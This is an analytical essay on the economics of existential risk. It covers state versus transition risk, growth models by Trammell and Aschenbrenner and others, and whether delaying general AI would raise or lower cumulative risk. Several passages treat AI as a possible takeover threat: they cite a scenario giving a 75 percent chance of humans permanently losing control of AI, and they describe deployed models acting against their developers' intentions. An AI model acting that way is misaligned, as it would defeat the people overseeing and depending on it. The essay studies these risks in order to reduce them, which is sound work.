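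David Bernard raises the same worry about decisions in a report for Rethink Priorities. He lists 18 premises behind the view that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable because aligned AI will end the time of perils. Some are about AI, while others include that the future will be good and that morality requires us to give enormous weight to future lives. He thinks it is reasonable to assign a low probability to all of them being true. Anyone who relied on this argument alone would have to base their decisions on a probability below 1 percent, and possibly far below.

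In Thorstad's model, an astronomical estimate of the value of reducing existential risk therefore depends on the possibility of a long, safe future. High risk today adds to that estimate only if such a future is possible. This does not show that reducing existential risk has little expected value. Someone who maximizes expected value may accept the astronomical estimate, but someone who distrusts tiny probabilities has reason to disregard it.

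### People alive now

There is reason to prevent extinction even if humanity's future would be short. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. That figure holds whether humanity would otherwise last another 500 years or another million. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts benefits to the present generation, justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes. *High risk, low reward* grants that some safety work may be worthwhile on these grounds and does not challenge such work.

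For the same reason, people alive today benefit more from safety when the risk is higher. A constant extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year gives a 3.9 percent chance of extinction within the next 40 years, and 0.2 percent a year gives 7.7 percent. Halving the higher risk for those 40 years therefore saves about twice as many people alive today as halving the lower one.

Counting only people alive today gives more weight to global catastrophes short of extinction. A war that killed a billion people would kill an eighth as many of them as extinction would, though it might have little effect on the distant future. Forecasts for nuclear war and engineered pandemics put such events as much more likely than extinction, so they make up a larger part of the danger during a delay on this view. A delay would also deprive people alive today of any cures and other benefits that general AI would have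 brought in time to help them.

### What permanent risk means for a delay

Persistent background risk makes avoiding an AI catastrophe less valuable in the long run, because something else would probably end humanity later. For the same reason, it reduces the long-run loss from being exposed to other dangers for longer during a delay. Suppose a delay lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raises other existential risk by half a point. If humanity can expect another 1,000 years after surviving both, the delay gains about 20 years and loses about 5. If it can expect another million years, the delay gains about 20,000 years and loses about 5,000, so the gain is still four times the loss.

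Pessimism about the later future is therefore no argument for or against delay when we compare only existential risks. It matters when we add losses that do not depend on how long humanity survives, such as the medical progress that present people would miss. If those losses were equivalent to 20 years of human existence, the delay in this example would do more harm than good with a future of 1,000 years, but the losses would hardly matter with a future of a million years.

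If the hazard never approaches zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, and changing the speed of technology can change only its date. The date still matters, though the probability of eventual catastrophe doesn't reflect it. At a constant hazard h per year, the expected time until catastrophe is 1/h, so halving the hazard from 0.2 to 0.1 percent a year would raise the expected time from 500 years to 1,000. *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay arguing that catastrophic risk will persist, estimates that humanity will last another 8,200 years on average, which corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.012 percent a year.

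We can measure a delay in the same way, leaving aside the danger of an AI catastrophe on arrival. If general AI would permanently double the hazard from 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year, postponing it by ten years raises humanity's life expectancy from 500 to 505 years. If it would halve the hazard from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, the same delay lowers life expectancy from 1,000 to 990 years.

A delay shortens humanity's expected future much more if general AI would nearly eliminate the other dangers. If it would cut the hazard from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent a year, humanity could expect to last 100,000 years, and a ten-year delay would reduce that by about 985 years. The added chance of catastrophe during the wait is still only about 1 percent.

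## Risk from having a technology and risk from developing it

The life expectancies just given include only the risk that builds up year after year, before and after general AI arrives. They leave out the danger of the arrival itself. Other dangers come from developing something new, and slower progress affects these quite differently.

Nick Bostrom distinguishes these two kinds of risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from developing or introducing a new technology. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since one of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The total danger of a transition generally doesn't depend on how long it takes, so there is no presumption for or against postponing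 it.

### Sorting the hard cases

One way to tell state risks from transition risks is to imagine that all technological development stops tomorrow, in which case only the state risks would continue.

Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk because someone could launch existing missiles by mistake even if nobody invented anything new. The first atomic test, in July 1945, involved a possible transition risk. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, until calculations persuaded them it would not. If that danger had been real, it would have been just as great ten years later, and a delay would have helped only if physicists had used it to check their calculations. The test also helped create today's state risk, so one invention can bring both kinds of danger.

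A published method for making a dangerous pathogen poses a state risk, because people can use it for decades after publication and nobody can withdraw it. The research behind the method is harder to classify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a virology laboratory at the frontier of research as an example of transition risk, presumably because its experiments could go wrong in ways nobody has seen before. But a laboratory that repeats a known dangerous procedure every year is not developing anything new, and its risk grows with the number of years it operates.

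*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of using an AI model from the danger of training a stronger one. A deployed model poses a state risk, because the longer it is used, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model poses a transition risk, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. The distinction is less clear when a company lets anyone download a model. The release is a single decision, but the company cannot recall the copies, so the danger afterward resembles that of a published pathogen method.

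EA Forum infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because human-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be transition risks. This is plausible for Ord's total, in which AI is the largest entry, but less so for the background risk during a delay of general AI. Nuclear war is mostly a state risk, as is much of the danger from engineered pandemics, although part of Ord's estimate for pandemics probably reflects methods nobody has developed yet.

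### Time spent at each level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a world in which all risk is state risk. Each level of technology has its own hazard rate, which reflects both the weapons and the defenses that exist at that level. The risk at each level is its hazard rate multiplied by the time humanity spends there, and the cumulative risk is the sum across all levels.

In the following example, which is not from the paper, technology passes through three stages and then reaches a level where the hazard is negligible.

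| Stage | Hazard per year | Years at present speed | Risk incurred | Years at double speed | Risk incurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1% | 20 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.3% | 30 | 0.09 | 15 | 0.045 |
| Late | 0.05% | 40 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 90 | 0.13 | 45 | 0.065 |

At the present speed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.13), or about 12 percent. At double speed it is about 6 percent, because humanity spends half as long in each stage. But doubling the speed raises cumulative risk over the first 20 years from 0.02 to 0.04, because the most dangerous stage begins ten years sooner. People alive during those years might therefore conclude that faster progress was a mistake.

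With a continuous range of technology levels, the sum becomes an integral:

X = ∫ h(A)/g(A) dA

Here h(A) is the hazard at technology level A, and g(A) is the speed at which technology passes that level. Technology takes time dA/g(A) to advance by a small amount dA, so raising the speed at any level reduces the risk incurred there. Bostrom had made this point informally in *Superintelligence*.

If the hazard never falls toward zero, or falls too slowly, the cumulative risk is infinite. A temporary acceleration then makes no difference, because it removes only a finite amount of that risk.

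A permanent acceleration can reduce risk more. Suppose the hazard is 10 percent per century now and falls in inverse proportion to the technology level, A. If A grows as 1 + t, with t in centuries, cumulative risk is 0.1 × ln(1 + t), which grows slowly but without limit. If A grows as (1 + t)², cumulative risk never exceeds 0.1, and the chance of surviving forever is about 90 percent. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe eventually certain, even if safer technology was within reach.

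These results depend on four assumptions:

1. The hazard depends only on the level of technology, and it is above zero at every level.
2. Technology keeps advancing without limit and passes through each level once.
3. The acceleration moves everything that affects the hazard forward together, including defenses, laws and institutions.
4. Developing a technology adds no danger beyond that of having it.

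The second assumption rules out a collapse that would force humanity to pass through the dangerous levels again. The third is hard to satisfy, because an international treaty may take ten years to negotiate however fast laboratories work. The result can fail if the timing of safety measures doesn't depend on the speed of research.

The model also gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if technology has raised the hazard so far, speeding it up because of this argument alone would mean acting in the "blind hope" that the trend reverses.

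### When the danger is in the next step

Without the fourth assumption, the speed of progress can itself affect the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on a power of the speed. In simplified form,

transition hazard = b × g^z

where b measures how dangerous new technology is and z measures how strongly the danger responds to speed. At twice the speed, the world completes a given amount of progress in half the time, so the total transition risk is proportional to g^(z−1).

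If z = 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard and halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. If z = 2, the yearly hazard quadruples and the total doubles. If z = 1/2, the yearly hazard rises by 41 percent and the total falls by 29 percent.

The value of z depends on whether new technologies are more dangerous when they arrive together. It would be greater than 1 if researchers learn from each experiment how to make the next one safer, because rushing would leave them less chance to apply those lessons. It would also be greater than 1 if two new dangers could combine to overwhelm defenses that would cope with either one alone. But z could be below 1 if one precaution protects against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens can do this, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. They do not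 estimate z, and it probably differs between technologies.

The economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of 2016 corresponds to z = 1. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, each proportional improvement in technology carries the same danger however quickly it comes, much like another pull of the trigger. If the hazard is b times the growth rate, raising technology from level A₀ to level A leaves a survival probability of

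S = (A₀/A)^b.

With b = 0.01, each doubling of technology carries a risk of 0.7 percent, and ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, carry a risk of 6.7 percent. Ten doublings take about 350 years at 2 percent growth and about 175 years at 4 percent, but the total risk is 6.7 percent either way.

In this model, endless progress therefore leads to catastrophe at any speed, because the survival probability approaches zero as A increases. Jones finds that stopping at some finite level of technology is best if the benefit of extra consumption falls fast enough as people grow richer.

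### Slowing down and stopping

If all risk is transition risk, stopping is the safest policy, because the world never takes the later steps. Slowing down only postpones those steps. A temporary pause also postpones them, but it lowers the risk if people use the time to make the next step safer. If there is also some state risk, a pause adds to the total risk for as long as it lasts.

Stopping can look attractive even when the main danger is a state risk. In the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one participant objected that the case for acceleration probably fails if present risk is low and future risk would peak very high, as it might with general AI.

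To put numbers on this objection, suppose the hazard is now 0.01 percent a year, and that further progress leads through a dangerous period with a cumulative risk of 1, followed by complete safety. The chance of catastrophe during that period is 63 percent. Doubling the speed of progress would reduce it to 39 percent. But if technology stopped where it is, the chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years would be only 9.5 percent, and the cumulative risk would take ten thousand years to reach 1.

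Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result still holds in this example, because stagnation eventually leads to catastrophe and progress might not. But their result concerns the chance of surviving forever. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now, or about the next thousand years, would prefer to halt progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that caring about the short term can justify slowing technology. This leaves open whether anyone could enforce a halt for a thousand years.

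### The safest rate of growth

In the December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize earlier studies for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, quotes their explanation of why the safest growth rate is positive. If the transition hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk but shortens exposure to state risk. The two effects can balance at a finite growth rate, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

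A simple example, which is not from the paper, shows how this works. Let the state hazard be a constant a per year, and let the transition hazard be bg², where g is the growth rate of technology. The time needed for a given proportional improvement in technology is proportional to 1/g, so the risk incurred on the way is proportional to

(a + bg²)/g = a/g + bg.

The term a/g falls as growth speeds up, because the world spends less time exposed to the state hazard, while bg rises. The sum is smallest when its derivative, −a/g² + b, is zero, which gives

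g = √(a/b).

The two hazards are equal at the safest growth rate. If they are equal at 2 percent growth, 2 percent is the safest rate. If the transition hazard at 2 percent growth is four times the state hazard, the safest rate is 1 percent. The table gives the cumulative risk from one doubling of technology when the state hazard is 0.05 percent a year.

| Growth rate | Years per doubling | Risk if the hazards are equal at 2% growth | Risk if the transition hazard is four times larger at 2% growth |
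|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 | 0.074 | 0.087 |
| 1% | 69 | 0.043 | 0.069 |
| 2% | 35 | 0.035 | 0.087 |
| 4% | 17 | 0.043 | 0.147 |

If the transition hazard is four times larger, cutting growth from 2 to 1 percent lowers the cumulative risk by a fifth. Cutting it further to 0.5 percent brings the risk back to its level at 2 percent, and even slower growth raises it above that level. A general slowdown can therefore reduce risk only up to a point, and in this example the benefit is modest even at the best growth rate.

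The result also depends on z. If z = 1, a doubling carries the same transition risk at every speed, so faster growth is always safer if there is any state risk. If the two hazards are equal at 2 percent growth, the safest growth rate is about 3.2 percent for z = 1.5 and about 1.6 percent for z = 3.

The example compares speeds over a fixed amount of progress. If a and b stay constant, the cumulative risk grows without limit at any speed, so the example does not show that humanity can survive indefinitely.

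The conclusion that the safest growth rate is positive is fairly weak, because that rate could still be far below today's. If the transition hazard at 2 percent growth were a hundred times the state hazard, the safest rate in this example would be 0.2 percent. The claim that the safest rate "may easily be high" would be a much stronger objection to a slowdown. That claim relies partly on two indirect benefits of growth, earlier technical solutions and a greater willingness to spend on safety.

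Nobody has measured the ratio between the two hazards for the world as a whole. People can study existing arsenals and known pathogens, so there is some evidence about the state hazard. Evidence about the transition hazard is scarcer because that hazard depends on what people have yet to discover. Estimates of total risk over a century, such as Ord's, do not help much because they combine present dangers with those of technologies that may arrive decades from now.

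### What applies to a delay of general AI

The result about time spent at each level, the formula √(a/b) and the finding that the safest growth rate is positive all concern a general slowdown, so they compare different speeds along the same path. Delaying general AI changes the path, because it holds back one technology and not the others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccine research while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. They also stress that their conclusions are no argument against regulating the use of risky technologies.

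Existing nuclear weapons and published pathogen methods pose a state risk that continues throughout any delay of general AI. The transition risk from developing general AI does not shrink merely because the transition comes later.

The same reasoning applies to the pace of AI development. Gan assumes that the danger of training stronger models depends on how much capability rises, not how fast. On that assumption, slower development leaves this transition risk unchanged and extends the time that existing models are in use. A pause stops the transition risk only until development resumes.

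Gan uses an AI Futures Project scenario in which humans have a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of AI. At full speed, the scenario takes 18 months to go from the full automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The 75 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.39. If half of that were state risk and safety did not improve in the extra time, taking three years instead would raise the chance of catastrophe to about 88 percent. The case for slowing AI development thus depends on using the added time to make the models safer.

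Delaying general AI would also partly resemble a general slowdown if general AI would speed up research in every field. Suppose it would raise the growth of all technology from 2 to 20 percent a year, and that the state and transition hazards are equal when growth is 2 percent. If the transition hazard grows with the square of speed, the tenfold acceleration makes each doubling of technology about five times as risky. If the transition hazard is proportional to speed, the acceleration makes each doubling 45 percent less risky, because the world spends much less time at each dangerous level of technology.

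## Models in which growth first raises risk and then lowers it

Faster progress shortens a dangerous period only if the period has an end, and the previous models give no reason to expect one. Some economists think rising wealth is such a reason. As people grow richer, they value additional consumption less and staying alive more, so they eventually give up some consumption to make their technology safer. Existential risk would then rise in the early stages of growth and fall later, a path that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve.

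### Pollution and income

The economist Simon Kuznets suggested in 1955 that income inequality first rises and then falls as a country industrializes. In the 1990s economists noticed a similar pattern in pollution and called it the environmental Kuznets curve. Grossman and Krueger's *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995) compared air and water quality in countries with different incomes. Most kinds of pollution worsened as poor countries grew richer, then began to fall, usually before income per person reached $8,000 in 1985 dollars.

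David Stern later argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2004) that the statistical evidence for the curve was fragile and that countries do not all follow the same path. The curve is clearest for local pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, probably because the people who pay to remove them also breathe the cleaner air. It is much weaker for carbon dioxide, where most of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to other countries. Existential risk is more like carbon dioxide, since a country that makes an engineered pandemic less likely also protects everyone else.

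Nancy Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998) explains how pollution could first rise and then fall as an economy grows. In her model, cleaner production methods yield less output. A poor society uses the dirtiest and most productive methods, so its pollution rises in step with its output. Past a certain income, it begins to adopt cleaner methods. Pollution then falls if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough as people get richer. If that benefit shrinks slowly, pollution keeps growing, though more slowly than output.

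A society can recover from most pollution but not from an existential catastrophe. It can therefore survive in the long run only if the hazard rate falls fast enough for the cumulative risk to stay finite.

### Aschenbrenner's first model

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this idea to existential risk in a model that he drafted in 2019 and published as a working paper in 2020. In Aschenbrenner's draft, one sector of the economy makes consumption goods and another makes safety goods, such as pollution control, arms treaties and protective equipment for laboratories. Each sector employs workers, who produce the goods, and scientists, who find better ways to produce them. Society chooses how many people do research and how to divide both groups between the sectors. The hazard rate is

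hazard = δ̄ C^ε H^(−η)

where C is total consumption, H is the total amount of safety goods and δ̄ is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and η measures how strongly safety goods lower it. (Aschenbrenner writes β for η, but β has another meaning in the later model.) If consumption and safety both double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε−η). The outcome depends on how these two exponents compare:

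1. If ε is smaller than η, a larger economy is safer. The hazard falls toward zero even if society always devotes the same share of its people to safety.
2. If ε is moderately larger than η, a fixed share leads to disaster because the hazard grows without limit. But a society that gets richer may keep moving people into safety work, and if its preferences meet a condition explained below, it does so fast enough to bring the hazard down to zero.
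3. If ε is much larger than η, the hazard keeps growing even when nearly everyone works on safety, and catastrophe is certain.

The boundary between the last two cases depends on how productive research is. Let R be the long-run growth in output per person that goes with each percentage point of population growth. Catastrophe is certain if (ε − η)/η is greater than R. Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range for R of 0.5 to 2 and notes that recent evidence of sharply diminishing returns to research favors the lower end. His simulation uses ε = 0.4 and η = 0.3, so the ratio is one third, which is below that range, and survival is possible. With ε = 0.8 and η = 0.5, the ratio would be 0.6, and catastrophe would be certain if R were at the lower end of the range.

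Aschenbrenner thinks the second case is the most likely because output and existential risk have both grown greatly over the past century, while safety effort has risen from almost nothing. His formula allows this only if ε exceeds η. But he says he found no good data on safety spending, and he calls the third case "surprisingly possible". His inference also depends on attributing the whole rise in risk to the size of the economy, although nuclear risk fell in the 1990s while the world economy grew.

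In this model, new ideas come from people, so safety technology stops improving if the population stops growing. General AI that could do research would remove this limit for both safety research and dangerous research.

### A single choice between consumption and safety

The 2024 version, which Aschenbrenner wrote with Philip Trammell, replaces the two sectors with one choice. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume. A planner, meaning an imaginary policymaker who acts for everyone, chooses a number x between 0 and 1. Actual consumption is

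C = Ax.

At x = 1, society uses its technology entirely for consumption. At x = 0.9 it gives up a tenth of what it could consume, either by banning risky methods of production or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

hazard = δ̄ A^α x^β.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede to pessimists that better technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same, by assuming that α is positive. They also assume that β is greater than 1, so that the first sacrifices reduce the hazard the most, and that β is greater than α.

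Replacing x with C/A turns the hazard into δ̄ A^(α−β) C^β, which shows why the last assumption matters. If β is greater than α, society can lower the hazard by keeping consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If β is smaller than α, the hazard rises even then, and only a collapse in consumption could hold it down. The 2024 model excludes this second case by assumption, whereas the 2019 draft treated it as a real possibility.

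The planner weighs a little less consumption now against a slightly better chance of having a future. Let V be the value of civilization's future, discounted at whatever rate the planner uses, and let γ measure how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Cutting x by 1 percent sacrifices 1 percent of consumption and lowers the hazard by about β percent. The planner therefore compares

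C^(1−γ) with β × hazard × V.

The planner weighs the benefit of proportionally higher consumption against the expected damage from the extra risk. While technology is primitive, the benefit is larger even at x = 1, so the planner sacrifices no consumption and the hazard grows at α times the growth rate of technology. Technology eventually reaches a threshold where the benefit and the expected damage are equal, and from then on the planner keeps lowering x to keep them equal.

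A threshold exists at any discount rate, though an impatient planner reaches it later. The result therefore doesn't require the planner to care much about distant generations. A planner who expects a richer future also has more to protect, and so adopts stricter policies before the wealth arrives.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge an unattractive feature of their model: the hazard rises only while society makes no sacrifice for safety, and starts falling as soon as sacrifices begin. In reality, people began to spend on safety while the danger was still growing. Changing the hazard function near x = 1 reproduces this pattern without affecting what happens in the long run.

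### Why survival requires γ above 1

An extra dollar is worth C^(−γ) to someone who consumes C. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to 71 percent of its former level if γ is 0.5, to half if γ is 1, and to 35 percent if γ is 1.5.

After the threshold date, the planner keeps the two quantities equal, so the hazard is C^(1−γ)/(βV). If γ is greater than 1, the numerator shrinks toward zero as consumption grows, while the denominator approaches a ceiling because wellbeing has a maximum that consumption cannot raise. The hazard therefore falls exponentially, so the cumulative risk is finite and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

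If γ is less than 1, wellbeing has no maximum, and V grows as fast as C^(1−γ). The hazard then settles at a constant level above zero, which is eventually fatal. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. That is still too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe, because every tenfold increase in time adds the same amount of risk. For example, the years from 1,000 to 10,000 add as much as the years from 10,000 to 100,000.

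The table applies the formulas with α = 1, β = 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and technology that grows by 2 percent a year.

| γ | Long-run hazard | Long-run growth of consumption | Can humanity survive indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | 1.0% a year | No |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | 1.0% a year | No |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% a year | 0.8% a year | Yes |
| 2 | Falls by 0.67% a year | 0.67% a year | Yes |
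| 3 | Falls by 1% a year | 0.5% a year | Yes |

Studies of asset prices and of how people respond to wages mostly put γ above 1, and macroeconomists commonly use values up to 2. This evidence comes from people with ordinary incomes, but the model applies the same curvature to societies hundreds of times richer, for which no data exist.

Long-run survival also requires technology to keep growing fast enough. With γ = 1.5 and the other values above, technology that grows as a power of time, t^k, allows survival only if k is greater than 5. If progress slowed permanently to linear growth, catastrophe would be certain even under the best policy.

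### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner run their simulation with γ = 1.5 and the other values in the table. It begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 represents the present. They choose the starting level of technology so that a year of life is now worth four times average annual consumption, close to recent estimates for rich countries.

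The simulation sets today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year, to match the Stern Review. It also uses hazard function parameters chosen to make risk start falling around year 100, or about 2049, and to make the rise and fall easy to see on a graph. Because the present level of risk and the date of the peak are inputs, the simulation is not evidence that risk will peak at mid-century.

Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe forever, counting from today. That corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43. From the same formulas, the hazard rises by 2 percent a year to a peak of about 0.18 percent, and only about 0.03 of the cumulative risk comes before the peak. More than nine tenths comes afterward, while the world is growing safer, because the decline is so slow. In the long run, the hazard falls at a yearly rate of

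g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) = 2% × (1 × 0.5)/2.5 = 0.4%,

where g is the growth rate of technology. It falls slightly faster just after the peak, while the value of the future is still rising. At 0.4 percent a year, the hazard takes about 170 years to halve.

Even this slow decline requires a large sacrifice. The fraction x falls by 1.2 percent a year in the long run, so after a century at that rate society gives up 70 percent of what it could consume. Consumption still grows, but by only 0.8 percent a year, while technology advances by 2 percent.

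Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that technology jumps forward today by ten years' worth of progress. The jump removes ten years of exposure at roughly the present hazard, or 0.011 of cumulative risk, which raises the chance of long-run survival from 65 percent to about 65.7 percent. The gain comes entirely from the skipped years, because the hazard afterward follows the same path as before, only earlier.

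### What this means for a delay of a few years

The wealth effect works over centuries, so it has little influence on risk during a short delay. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and rises by 2 percent annually, as it does before the simulated peak, ten years add a cumulative risk of 1.11 percent. If it falls by 0.4 percent annually, the same ten years add 0.98 percent. Someone who thinks the world will become noticeably safer during a ten-year delay needs a reason other than economic growth, such as a specific new defense or a treaty.

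Cheaper safety would speed up the decline, but not by much. However large β is, the long-run rate of decline cannot exceed (γ − 1)g, which is 1 percent a year in this simulation. At that rate, the hazard would take about 70 years to halve.

But the rate of decline is proportional to economic growth, and general AI might raise growth a great deal. If it permanently doubled the growth rate of technology to 4 percent and brought no danger of its own, humanity would spend half as long at each level of technology. The cumulative risk would then be at most half of 0.43, and the chance of survival would rise from 65 percent to at least 81 percent. Delaying this acceleration by ten years would reduce that gain of at least 16 percentage points by only about 0.4 points, because nearly all of the benefit comes in later centuries.

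At 20 percent growth, the hazard would peak within two and a half years instead of 25, then fall by 4 percent a year. But x would also have to fall by 12 percent a year. Governments would need to impose within a few years the restrictions that the original simulation spreads over decades, and it seems unlikely that they could legislate so quickly.

### Policy and the danger of new discoveries

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add transition risk to this model by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to the power z. Without a policy response, faster progress raises the total risk if z is greater than 1.

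An optimal policy changes this condition, because a planner who faces a greater danger accepts larger sacrifices. After the threshold date, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

z < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5. Before the threshold, the planner makes no sacrifices, so the limit is still 1.

Suppose z is 2 and progress briefly doubles in speed. Without a policy response, the total risk would double. With the optimal response, the yearly hazard rises by only 32 percent and the total risk falls by about a third, but the planner has to cut consumption by 43 percent for as long as the acceleration lasts.

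The result also assumes that one sacrifice of consumption protects against many dangers at once. This is true of wastewater monitoring but not of laboratory safety equipment. If two risky experiments take place in the same year, society can, in the model, halve both risks by halving consumption for that year. If they take place in different years, society must halve consumption in both. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the overall effect of speed on this kind of risk ambiguous, and they do not claim to have studied it thoroughly.

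### Does consumption cause the danger?

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, according to a *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, but he thinks it misidentifies the source of risk. In Aschenbrenner's first model, consumption drives the hazard, which fits climate change fairly well. But the most worrying risks, such as engineered pandemics and AI, plausibly come from the growth of technology, and consuming less would not make a known method for building a pathogen less dangerous.

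Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that their newer model is robust to this criticism. They are partly right, because the hazard now rises with the level of technology itself, and x covers bans and protective services as well as lower consumption. But the model still relies on the assumption that β exceeds α, meaning that sacrifices can reduce the danger from existing technology by enough to outweigh new dangers as they appear. This seems reasonable for nuclear arsenals, which governments own and can dismantle, but less certain for published biological methods, which a government can only make harder to use.

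Thorstad's objection therefore no longer refutes the model, but it raises a possibility the model doesn't rule out. If every advance created dangers that no affordable precaution could contain, β would be below α, and economic growth would not prevent catastrophe.

### Policy that falls short of the ideal

Unlike the planner in the model, real governments do not always respond correctly. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, estimates that the chance of existential catastrophe over a decade is 1.85 percent, and that $400 billion of well-chosen spending in that decade would lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, this spending would save 340,000 American lives in expectation, at a cost of about $1.2 million each. US agencies routinely value a life at more than $10 million, yet governments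 have not funded this protection.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same estimate to calibrate β. The spending would cost about 0.064 percent of the world's consumption and lower the risk by about 5.4 percent, which implies that β is at least 87. With β close to that value, the planner in the simulation would already be spending heavily on safety instead of waiting until 2049. Either Shulman and Thornley greatly overestimate how much the spending would lower the risk, or present policy is far from optimal.

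Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion about AI in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a planner with realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to lower even a small chance of extinction, and they call current spending on AI safety alarmingly low. If the danger cannot be eliminated, their planner may prefer not to build AI that can replace all human labor. This result comes from the same curvature that produces the Kuznets curve. When wellbeing has a maximum, further growth soon adds little to it, while extinction would end it entirely. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, people already enjoy two thirds of the highest wellbeing that any amount of consumption could provide.

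Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that growth still brings safety sooner even if policy is not optimal today, as long as governments eventually balance the value of safety against that of consumption. Slowing technology would reduce cumulative risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting. In a rough test using the simulation, if governments ignored the threshold for fifty years and then adopted the ideal policy, the hazard would reach nearly 0.5 percent a year, and the chance of survival would fall from 65 to about 60 percent. A policy failure that never ended would make catastrophe certain.

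In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes the world safer mainly by bringing severe regulation sooner, so their results are not an argument against regulation. They mention the investor Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto and say that anyone who thinks regulation should never become severe must find other reasons. 2PM overlooks this when it advises business leaders to outrun risk instead of waiting. If a society grew faster but never accepted stricter rules, its risk would keep rising.

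### Rivals who do not act as one

Suppose that instead of one planner acting for the whole world, ten equal countries each choose their own x. The hazard depends on the average of their contributions, and each country counts only the harm to itself. Each country then makes the whole sacrifice for its own contribution but receives only a tenth of the benefit. With the simulation's parameters, the hazard still falls by 0.4 percent a year in the long run, but it is about six times as high as under a single planner. The threshold date also comes more than seventy years later.

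Rivalry can be more harmful than this if being first brings an advantage. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build general AI. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. Giving each firm more resources always brings general AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on whether the market is above or below that critical size. The model is about companies, but governments that fear falling behind in weapons or AI have a similar incentive.

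In both cases greater wealth alone does not solve the problem. In the ten-country example, an agreement that made each country count everyone's losses would cut the long-run hazard by 84 percent. At 0.4 percent a year, growth would take about 460 years to achieve the same cut.

### How much depends on the formulas

Nobody has measured the shape of the hazard function, so the results would mean little if they depended on the exact exponents. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore prove more general versions for γ above 1. They still assume that a given percentage change in x affects the hazard at least as much as the same percentage change in technology, and they assume that further sacrifices are never more effective than earlier ones. Under these assumptions, faster growth never lowers the chance of long-run survival, and raises it if it is already positive.

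If the hazard is proportional to consumption, however, so that α and β both equal 1, humanity can't escape catastrophe even under the best policy. Consumption would have to stop growing, and the hazard would still never approach zero. For some other hazard functions too, the planner keeps technology advancing but uses controls so strict that consumption stops growing. Someone could therefore favor an end to consumption growth and still accept the argument for faster technological progress.

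A participant in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* questioned whether speed is the right thing to study, since most people who worry about existential risk try to raise the share of resources going to safety at a given growth rate. The simulation supports this focus on safety. Halving the hazard at every level of technology would raise the chance of survival from 65 to about 81 percent, the same gain as permanently doubling the growth rate with no change in policy. The ten-year leap would improve survival no more than a permanent 2.6 percent cut in the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the compatible conclusion that people who care only about survival should support well-targeted safety measures that do little damage to technological progress in general.

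### Do richer societies buy more safety?

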